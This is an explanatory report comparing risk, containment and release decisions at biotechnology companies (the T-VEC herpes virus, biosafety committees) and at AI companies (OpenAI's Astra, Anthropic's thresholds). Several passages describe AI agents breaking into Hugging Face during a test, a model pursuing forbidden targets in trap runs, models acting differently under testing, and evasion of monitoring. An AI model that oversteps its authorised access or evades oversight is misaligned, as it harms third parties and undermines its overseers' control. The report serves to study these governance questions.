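# How biotechnology and AI companies decide on risk, containment and release

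## What these companies decide, and how outsiders can know

Biotechnology companies alter the genes of viruses, microbes, plants and animals to make medicines, crops and industrial products. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of data to write, reason and code, and increasingly to act on computers by themselves. Some of this work could severely harm people who never dealt with the company, for instance if an engineered microbe infected someone outside the laboratory or a model helped an attacker break into a hospital's network. The law sets limits, which are tighter for biotechnology than for AI, and the companies decide how much danger to accept within them.

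These companies repeatedly decide four things: how hazardous the work is, how to contain it, whether to release it, and whether to stop. Containment is the set of physical, technical and procedural measures that keep an organism or a model away from people and systems it is not meant to reach. Release means letting it out of that containment, whether to a few patients or testers or to the public. The decisions don't always come in this order. A company can reassess the hazard mid-project because of a test result, and it can stop without there having been an accident. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Companies make many of these decisions at a gate, a point where a project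 cannot continue until a named person or body has approved it.

### One virus and one model

Talimogene laherparepvec, or T-VEC, is a herpes virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours. Researchers took the original virus from a fever blister and chose it for its ability to kill tumour cells in the laboratory, according to the review *Talimogene Laherparepvec*. They deleted both copies of a gene that makes herpes dangerous to nerve tissue, deleted another that helps the virus escape the immune system, and inserted a human gene for a protein that draws immune cells to the tumour. In the United States, a local institutional biosafety committee is the first to review laboratory work of this kind, and it sets the containment before the work begins.

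Tests in mice followed. Before moving from animals to people, a developer needs permission from a drug regulator and an ethics committee. In the first human trial, reported in 2006, the dose depended on whether a patient already had antibodies to herpes. Patients with antibodies received the highest doses. Investigators capped the dose for the other patients at ten million infectious units per millilitre, and all of these patients later developed antibodies, according to *HSV-1 Oncolytic Viruses from Bench to Bedside*. The trial was already a release, years before any sale, because it put a live engineered virus into people who would go home.

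In 2015, members of two advisory panels to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 22 to 1 for approval of Imlygic, Targeted Oncology reported. The agency approved the drug on 27 October, according to its announcement, reproduced in *FDA Approves Imlygic* (2015). The European Medicines Agency also assessed the drug, including its risk to the environment. Some questions remained open after sales began. Amgen (2015), the drug's maker, had told the FDA panels that its plans for later work included a patient registry and a study of shedding, the escape of live virus from a treated patient's body.

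OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put its model Astra through a very different set of checks in the summer of 2026. The rules came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a published policy on severe risks of the kind AI companies usually call a safety framework. It uses capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI commits to not releasing a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" threshold, this duty begins during development.

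On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It had also halted some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

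Astra was cleared for release 25 days after its first notice, while T-VEC was approved nine years after its first human trial was reported. The intervals aren't directly comparable, because a cancer drug must also be shown to work, which takes years of following patients. Who could block the release matters more. The FDA could have refused to approve Amgen's drug, whereas OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and accepted the result itself, with an internal advisory group and some outside testers involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's acceptance of risk before release.

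### Hazard, risk and the person who accepts what remains

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk is how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. A live herpes virus in a syringe is a hazard, and the risk to the nurse holding it depends on how often needles slip and what an infection would do to her. A safeguard lowers the likelihood or the severity of harm. Developers can build one into the product, as T-VEC's designers did when they removed the gene that lets the virus damage nerves, or add one outside it, such as rules for handling the drug in the clinic.

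AI developers use both sorts. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, against 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent got past the refusals trained into the model, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch such requests in use. The risk that remains after all safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and part of it is unknown. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of Risk Management Plan for Imlygic (Talimogene Laherparepvec)* covers "missing information" as well as the known risks of T-VEC and the ways to reduce them. This is useful because a short list of known dangers may only mean that few people have looked.

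Accidents and misuse call for different safeguards. Biologists distinguish biosafety, which concerns accidental release or exposure, from biosecurity, which concerns the possible deliberate use of the material to do harm; *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, defines both terms. For Astra, OpenAI similarly distinguished malicious users from unauthorised actions by the model itself.

Someone, known as the risk owner, then has to accept the remaining risk, and a company with clear rules can name that person. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and on allocating responsibility for it. Accepting a risk also requires a standard, and companies are looser about setting one. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that AI companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through what they do. According to NDTV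 Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told prospective investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

Some companies assess only marginal risk, which is the risk their own model adds to what other developers would create anyway. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equivalent is already available, but it is weaker for a series of releases. If ten successive releases each raise the total risk by 2 per cent, the total rises by about 22 per cent, even though no one ever decided to accept an increase that large.

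### Who bears the harm and who has the information

A risk owner is seldom the person who would suffer. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear a tenth through lawsuits and lost business. Buying the safeguard would leave society $40 million better off but the company $5 million worse off. A company that bears a share *s* of the harm has a financial reason to buy a safeguard only if it costs less than *s* times the harm it prevents. For a catastrophe, *s* is small because no company can pay out more than it owns.

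In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened. How much a company knows about its own work depends on its monitoring.

AI developers still know far more than outsiders about what data they trained a model on, which safety problems arose during development and how the model scored on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that much of this stays undisclosed. Most safety testing remains inside the companies, as Kumari observed in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The gap is widest for internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, often before any public release. *AI Behind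 Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies will use the most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. Many of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected the same of models that can speed up AI research itself, partly because such models are worth more to their makers in internal use than on sale. That is a forecast by people close to the industry, though, and others in the same study expected competition and the need for money to push companies to release such models.

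Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) counts models and the methods of building and evaluating them among legitimate trade secrets, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that detailing safeguards could help an adversary get around them. But secrecy also weakens the reward for being careful, because customers who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one will not pay extra for the care. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to AI. It concludes that audits and certificates have value because they are costly to fake, but that only liability will restore the incentive where much of the harm falls on outsiders. Liability needs a traceable cause, however, and harm from an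 AI model can be hard to trace to any one design choice or company.

In biotechnology, too, insiders know more than outsiders, but the law narrows this gap for medicines by requiring companies to show the regulator their data before they can sell a drug. Patients in a trial also consent to the risk and may benefit from the treatment, whereas people living near a laboratory have not consented to the risks it poses.

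### Where organisms and models differ

An engineered microbe or insect that establishes itself in the wild can multiply on its own, and it may be impossible to collect again. This danger is why regulators ask about shedding and the environment as well as about the patient. The danger varies with the design. For example, T-VEC's makers altered it to multiply mainly in tumour cells.

How a developer releases an AI model determines whether it can take the model back. A company can correct, restrict or switch off a model hosted on computers it controls. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them. Hosting sites can later remove their copies, but no one can recall the rest, and users can strip out the safeguards. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect, although the *International AI Safety Report* had identified no publicly confirmed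 case as of December 2025. In a letter to California's governor in October 2026, OpenAI argued that no universal off-switch exists. According to the Russian-language report *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), someone may have to halt training, isolate an agent, cut its access to tools or suspend a service, depending on the case, and a developer cannot always disable independent copies of an open-weight model. Even a perfect off-switch cannot reverse what a system has already done, so turning off the agents in July could not undo the break-in.

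A good test result also supports a weaker conclusion for an AI model than for a drug. T-VEC's investigators could raise the dose in steps and observe the effects, and being in a trial does not change how a virus behaves. Experiments have shown that some AI models, by contrast, act differently when they are being tested. Pre-release tests also miss much of what happens once millions of people use a model for purposes nobody tested.

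Biotechnology's rules are also much older than AI's. The US National Institutes of Health issued its first guidelines on engineered genetic material in 1976. AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR. By December 2025 twelve companies had one. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. Their contents are still changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, sixteen months after the previous version, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

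Established biosafety rules also have faults. Robilotti, Zeitouni and Orloff (2023), in *Biosafety and biohazard considerations of HSV-1–based oncolytic viral immunotherapy*, complain that weakened herpes viruses are often subject to the same precautions as the wild virus. *Into the clinic* (Rehman, Silk and colleagues, 2016) reports that worry about handling a live virus was one reason American clinics were slow to adopt T-VEC. Decades of practice also haven't settled how much risk is acceptable, so AI companies can't adopt a ready-made answer from biotechnology. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* finds that discussions of biosafety have dealt mostly with scientific and technical matters and seldom with ethics.

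### The kinds of evidence and their biases

Published policies are the easiest evidence to get. They show what a company intends, or what it is willing to have others think it intends. If a policy includes a clause about halting development, outsiders can tell that management accepted the clause, but not whether anyone would invoke it a week before a launch. The *International AI Safety Report* found that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard for outsiders to judge how consistently companies follow their own practices.

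Company disclosures are closer to events, but the company chooses when to publish and which figures to include. In its statements on Astra, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This is weak evidence, because it rests on tests OpenAI ran itself after the attack, and the company had every reason to want that result. OpenAI also admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring had not covered all training and other runs with tools. This is stronger evidence, because the admission hurt the company.

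A share prospectus tends to err toward listing too many risks, because investors may sue a company that leaves one out. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing concerns risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, which also quotes a specialist on how common such long lists are. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that management thinks the event is likely. The filing is also written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it says little about risks to everyone else.

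Surveys and interviews can show ordinary practice, which rarely makes the news, but their samples are small and over-represent people willing to talk about safety. For *Integrating safety, security, sustainability, and social responsibility principles into the U.S. bioeconomy*, researchers spoke in 2023 to 31 leaders from the membership of a single biomanufacturing body, BioMADE, and promised not to name them. Anonymity encourages candour but makes the answers impossible to check. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* draws on 17 people, nine of them from industry. Its interviewers began to hear the same answers about halfway through and took this as a sign that they had asked enough people, but senior staff at established companies may well share views that others don't hold. *Unmet Expectations* covers scientists at one academic institution, so it is only indirect evidence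 about companies.

Official inquiries can often demand documents and question witnesses, and they produce the most detailed accounts of how a decision was made. But they nearly always follow a failure. A committee that refuses a dangerous experiment gets no inquiry, and without a count of such refusals, inquiries can't show how often the process fails. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning that mattered look more obvious than it did among many others at the time.

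Court records include internal messages and sworn testimony that a company would never have published. But the lawyers on each side choose what to submit, and a settlement can end a case before the most revealing documents become public. Leaks come out sooner but are less complete. A single leaked memo may record a view the company rejected, and whoever leaked it had a reason to choose it.

Staff who testify or speak to the press may have been in the meeting where the decision was made. But each saw it from only one position in the company, some left on bad terms, and those who stayed may have shares or a job to protect. Their accounts are most useful for details that others can confirm, such as a date, a skipped test or the name of the person who signed, and least useful for what leaders privately believed.

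## How a hazard is classified and matched to safeguards

Before choosing safeguards, a company must classify the danger of its work. Biologists use four grades that a government agency maintains. AI companies write their own thresholds and can only tell whether a model has crossed one by testing it once it exists.

### From a risk group to a biosafety level

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sorts microbes into four risk groups by what they do to healthy adults. Risk Group 1 agents, such as baker's yeast, cause no disease. Risk Group 2 agents, such as the herpes virus from which T-VEC is made, cause illness that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Group 3 agents, such as HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium, cause serious or lethal disease that doctors may be able to treat. Risk Group 4 agents cause lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment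 or vaccine. Ebola virus remains in this group even though a vaccine against one species now exists.

A biosafety level describes the laboratory. At level 1, staff work on an open bench. At level 2, entry is restricted, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for any step that could splash or create a mist. At level 3, they do all open handling in such cabinets, in a room where air flows inward. At level 4, they wear suits with their own air supply or reach into sealed cabinets through gloves.

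The organism's risk group gives a first estimate of the biosafety level. The lead scientist and the institutional biosafety committee then adjust that estimate based on how the team has modified the organism and plans to use it.

Suppose a company wants to study how a cancer-promoting gene turns healthy human cells malignant. It delivers the gene with a lentiviral vector, a particle built from HIV. HIV is in Risk Group 3, so the first guess is containment at level 3.

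The vector needs less containment because of how it is designed. Its makers remove most of HIV's genes and put the few needed to assemble a particle on separate pieces of DNA, which stay behind in the cells that produce it. A finished particle can enter a cell and insert its cargo, but it cannot copy itself. Several pieces of DNA would have to recombine by chance to produce a virus that could spread. Under NIH guidance, biosafety level 2, sometimes with extra precautions, is therefore suitable for most laboratory work with these vectors.

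An HIV-based vector that carries a cancer-promoting gene is a reason for stricter containment, because if a needle slips, the vector can insert that gene into the worker's own cells even though it cannot multiply. Makers also usually replace HIV's coat protein with one from another virus, which lets the particle enter many more kinds of cell. A committee worried about these risks may keep the room at biosafety level 2 but require some level 3 practices, such as doing every open step in a safety cabinet and using blunt instruments instead of sharp ones where possible. The safeguards also depend on the planned procedures, since a tube that breaks in a centrifuge can create much more mist than growing cells in a covered dish. Separate NIH rules for large-scale work apply to cultures above 10 litres.

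No formula combines these factors, so one committee may give most weight to the number of unlikely events it would take for the virus to spread again, and another to the harm the cargo could do even if none of them happened. NIH rules allow lower containment for strains that have irreversibly lost what made them dangerous, but someone has to request it and provide the data. If nobody does, a weakened virus stays in the same class as its parent. Robilotti and her co-authors complain that this happens with modified herpes viruses.

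### From a threat model to a tier

AI developers start with a threat model, an account of who could cause what harm with a model, and how. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It sets three tiers of capability for cyber attacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

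| Tier | Cyber attacks | CBRN weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help no better than public sources, or material help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes multi-step tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection |
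| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

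The third cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for self-improvement. It has no developed tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and says that monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing beforehand.

One reason for the gap is that OpenAI prefers hazards it can measure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits formal tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle it through terms of service and monitoring instead. Requiring risks to be measurable keeps the thresholds testable, but it excludes dangers that may be just as serious and have no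 good test.

Before deployment, OpenAI runs quick tests as a proxy for the real danger and compares the scores with levels it set in advance. If a score is high enough, the company looks for stronger evidence, for instance from red-teaming, in which experts try to get the model to do dangerous work. OpenAI then decides whether the model has reached a tier by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It matches safeguards to the finding and assesses the residual risk, but its framework sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. If OpenAI accepts the risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they would fail.

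The baseline also affects the result. For its second CBRN tier, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from calling a model harmless merely because last year's model was nearly as dangerous.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that Astra might be at the Critical level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. None of its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had rated above High.

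OpenAI added safeguards while the classification was still in doubt. It already required monitoring whenever models of Sol's ability or above used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After 7 August, it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools, as it explained later that month. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, so even a provisional classification required considerable extra computing power.

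Astra then scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed Sol on this version, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

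The threshold that OpenAI declared met on 1 September has two conditions, either of which is enough. The published results mostly concern the first, which is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many" well-defended critical systems. A browser and an operating system are important examples, but whether they count as "many" is a matter of judgement. The finding is more credible because it delayed OpenAI's own product, although the label is also advertising for the model's power.

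The threshold is based on Astra's capabilities, but the case for accepting the residual risk also depends on how it tends to behave. OpenAI set traps in a simulation of the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Sol, with its usual safeguards off, went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in none. The result supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is better behaved, at least in testing. In accepting the residual risk, OpenAI also relied on new monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions.

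### Opus 5.5 between two biological thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. In practice, this means a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

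Anthropic's evidence on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, included two long virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.77 and 0.89, where 0.80 marks notable ability. On multiple-choice questions with images, it scored 0.47, about twice the expert average of 0.22. For seven of ten pathogens, it also designed DNA fragments that got past the screening DNA suppliers use. These three tests concern known weapons. For new weapons, Anthropic used tasks such as designing RNA sequences with a desired function, on which the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had already tested 57 people.

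Anthropic treated Opus 4.8 as having CB-1 capabilities. It applied filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, limited who could obtain exemptions, and secured the model's weights against theft. It described the remaining catastrophic risk in this category as "very low but not negligible". For CB-2 it ran only automated tests, because it judged Opus 4.8 to be weaker than Mythos Preview. It had already placed Mythos Preview below the CB-2 threshold because of that model's limits in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement.

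Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for that model, a report on the model's tests and risks, the company again found CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, a version of Mythos 5.1 for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different levels of safeguards, so two products can share a hazard but pose different risks.

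Comparing a new model with a tested predecessor saves effort and is reasonable for a single step, but small differences add up over a series of models, as small marginal risks do. Anthropic's fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023, helps only if the company runs full tests to compare later models with it, including tests that need human experts.

### How far the biosafety analogy holds

Anthropic modelled its first classification, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), on the biosafety levels. It set them out in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it published in September 2023. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 covered those that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic planned to define higher levels later. Each level had required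 safeguards for securing and deploying the model.

Both systems follow the sensible principle that precautions should grow with the hazard, and both leave room for judgement. They differ most in when the hazard can be assessed. A committee reviewing the HIV vector can draw on decades of knowledge about HIV before work begins, whereas an AI developer has to train a model, or at least part of it, to learn what it can do. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model. A year later, the company conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind (Anthropic, 2026).

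In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that adding a single immune-system gene to mousepox virus had produced a strain that killed mice naturally resistant to the disease. The parent virus's classification had not indicated this risk. The hazard of an engineered organism, like that of an AI model, comes partly from a combination that nobody has observed before.

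A laboratory knows what Biosafety Level 3 requires before a Risk Group 3 virus arrives. AI companies have often named a level first and worked out its safeguards later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. In August 2026, with Astra already in development, the company was still defining and installing stronger security. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped setting out escalating levels in advance, calling the practice "overly rigid", but kept the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic has a point, since safeguards written years early for an unknown model may be the wrong ones, but writing them late leaves less time to build them.

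Developers might narrow the timing gap by measuring general ability during training. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI would combine it with other tests. Developers can track perplexity during training, but they cannot tell from it which dangerous tasks the model will master. OpenAI accepted that no such score guarantees control.

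### Ambiguous tests and costly thresholds

If a model cannot do the easier version of a dangerous task used in a capability test, it probably cannot do the real one. Success is harder to interpret, because the real task involves obstacles that the test leaves out. OpenAI accepts that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

A model's failure on a test can also mislead if the testers did not bring out its full abilities. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Better tools can also raise a model's abilities after testing, so OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

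As models improve, more of them pass the easy tests, and companies have to rely more on judgment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, which was then one of its thresholds for AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage so that it would not have to rely entirely on those assessments.

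One remedy is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever a company cannot rule that out. OpenAI did so with Astra. Anthropic had done the same in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which it released under ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with such weapons, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The rule is cautious, but because doubt alone triggers stronger safeguards, a company that wants to avoid their cost has a reason to feel less doubt.

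Anthropic has said that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that this was one of the company's justifications for its 2026 rewrite of the policy, which weakened the link between thresholds and future safeguards. The change makes it easier to report a crossing honestly, but the finding then has less effect on safeguards. Williams and Freund accept much of Anthropic's reasoning but object that the company still largely evaluates its own work.

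Other companies have tried to ease the jump in safeguards at each threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches its main thresholds, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. OpenAI's November proposal would have all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before each new threshold, so that careful companies would not lose out commercially. Companies would then have less to lose by declaring that a model had reached a threshold, provided that someone other than the developer checked the claim.

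### Definitions revised near a launch

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of the RSP. The ASL-3 security standard already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working under state control. The new version excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor and left the details to a changelog, but it narrowed the standard eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic placed under ASL-3.

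OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released its model o3. Fortune reported that the old framework barred the release of any model above "medium" risk, while the new one allowed the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards. The old ratings for release already took safeguards into account, so the change was smaller than this contrast suggests. OpenAI said it revised the framework to set sharper criteria and stronger requirements for safeguards, which would matter more as models became more capable.

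Anthropic reworded CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two days before it published the Opus 4.8 system card. Under the earlier wording, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must be able to substitute for scarce experts, but the weapons need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. The threshold therefore requires more help from the model than before, but less potential harm. Anthropic called the change a clarification, printed both versions side by side, and argued that its past reasons for placing models below the threshold would hold under either.

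That argument covered past models, but Mythos 5 was a harder case. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but still fell short of CB-2. Significant help to such attackers resembles the old threshold, so the choice of wording matters much more for Mythos 5 than it did for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 still may not have crossed the old threshold, which also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19.

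On 24 February 2026, Anthropic also raised its threshold for AI research. The previous test was whether a model could automate entry-level research, which Anthropic had said two weeks earlier it was struggling to rule out. It replaced this with whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one year. In April it clarified that "progress" meant AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons since the previous report.

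None of these dates proves a bad motive. Staff are likely to discover what is wrong with a rule when they first prepare to apply it, and they have to apply it at a launch. Companies also learn from their tests, and a threshold that nobody could revise would soon measure the wrong thing. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed a rule to correct it or because the change was convenient.

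NIH publishes proposed changes to its guidelines and takes public comment on significant ones, so a laboratory cannot rewrite a risk group to suit an experiment it has planned. AI companies have no comparable delay. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI presents material changes to a board committee and publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update, so it could revise a tier, release a model and then explain the change.

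## Who decides at biotechnology companies

At a biotechnology company, the scientist who wants to do an experiment is usually the first to judge its risk. Suppose the company with the HIV-based vector is ready to start work on its cancer-promoting gene. Its lead scientist assesses the danger, proposes a level of containment and writes a protocol. A biosafety officer advises on the protocol and inspects the laboratory. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) then approves the work, asks for changes or refuses. Senior managers appoint the committee and decide whether to fund the project.

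In the United States this sequence comes from the NIH Guidelines, the rules on engineered genetic material. Some companies must follow them, some choose to, and others do not follow them. NIH intends to replace the Guidelines and published a draft of the new policy in its *Request for Comment* (August 2026). The draft keeps the sequence but changes several of the powers within it.

### From the bench to the committee

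The lead scientist may not begin until the committee has approved the protocol, and must return to the committee before making a change that could affect the risk. The scientist also trains the laboratory staff and corrects their mistakes. The first risk assessment is the work of this same scientist, who knows the experiment best but also has the most to gain from a quick approval.

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) can only review work it knows about. In June 1987, Gary Strobel of Montana State University released engineered bacteria into 14 elm trees to test a treatment for Dutch elm disease. He did not ask his IBC for a review until 25 days later. The committee's chairman had already written to every department to ask about such projects, but Strobel had not replied, according to *Biotechnology* (1987), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The committee later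 concluded that the NIH Guidelines probably did not cover his strain, although federal pesticide rules did. Strobel received a reprimand.

The biosafety officer inspects laboratories, investigates accidents, and reports violations to the committee and the company. Under the current Guidelines, a company must appoint an officer if it works at biosafety level 3 or 4 or grows engineered organisms in large volumes. NIH's draft would require one for levels 3 and 4 and for organisms with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows. The draft lists large culture volumes as a factor that can change the risk, but would not require an officer for large volumes alone. A company that ferments engineered microbes at low containment could therefore give the officer's duties to another official.

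Biosafety officers depend on their employer for pay and staff. Gillum and Vogel (2022) described biosafety posts as often badly paid, with high turnover, and noted that federal research grants do not cover them. Pay may have been less of a problem than they suggest, since 125 of the 216 US biosafety professionals who gave their salaries in a spring 2024 survey earned more than $100,000. But the survey probably missed people who had left badly paid biosafety jobs.

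Managers may also overrule the officer. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, attached anonymous comments from its members to a letter it sent NIH in March. One member complained of "negotiation" between scientists and management over safety levels, and wanted a national standard that nobody could lower to save on production costs. The member also wanted an outside regulator to approve any restart of production after a serious breach. The complaint is unverified and only one other member endorsed it, but its mention of production suggests that it came from a company.

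The committee's own review can be thorough. Zach Adelman, who chaired the IBC at Virginia Tech, described to the science magazine Undark how he handled protocols of 50 to 100 pages (*The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees*, 2022). He gave each one to members who knew the subject, or to a reviewer at another institution if nobody did. The committee then discussed the scientist's experience, laboratory and training. Adelman was seeking tenure at the time and sometimes had to tell senior colleagues that their work fell short. An employee on a company's IBC can find it similarly hard to criticize a project that matters to the managers who set her salary.

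### The committee's members and powers

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) needs at least five members, who together must be able to assess the research and its risks to staff, the public and the environment. Two of them must have no other connection with the institution, because their job is to represent the surrounding community. At a company, the other members may all be employees. Members may not help approve a project that they work on or have a direct financial interest in. It is less clear whether this rule applies to an employee whose shares would rise if a colleague's experiment succeeded.

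The outside members are often specialists. GAO found in 1987 that most had a background in genetic engineering, and Undark found 35 years later that many were scientists or biosafety experts. In GAO's survey, 63 per cent of company committee chairs said outside members sometimes raised scientific issues nobody else would have, compared with 42 per cent of chairs at public institutions. But someone from the same field may not think of the questions a neighbour would ask.

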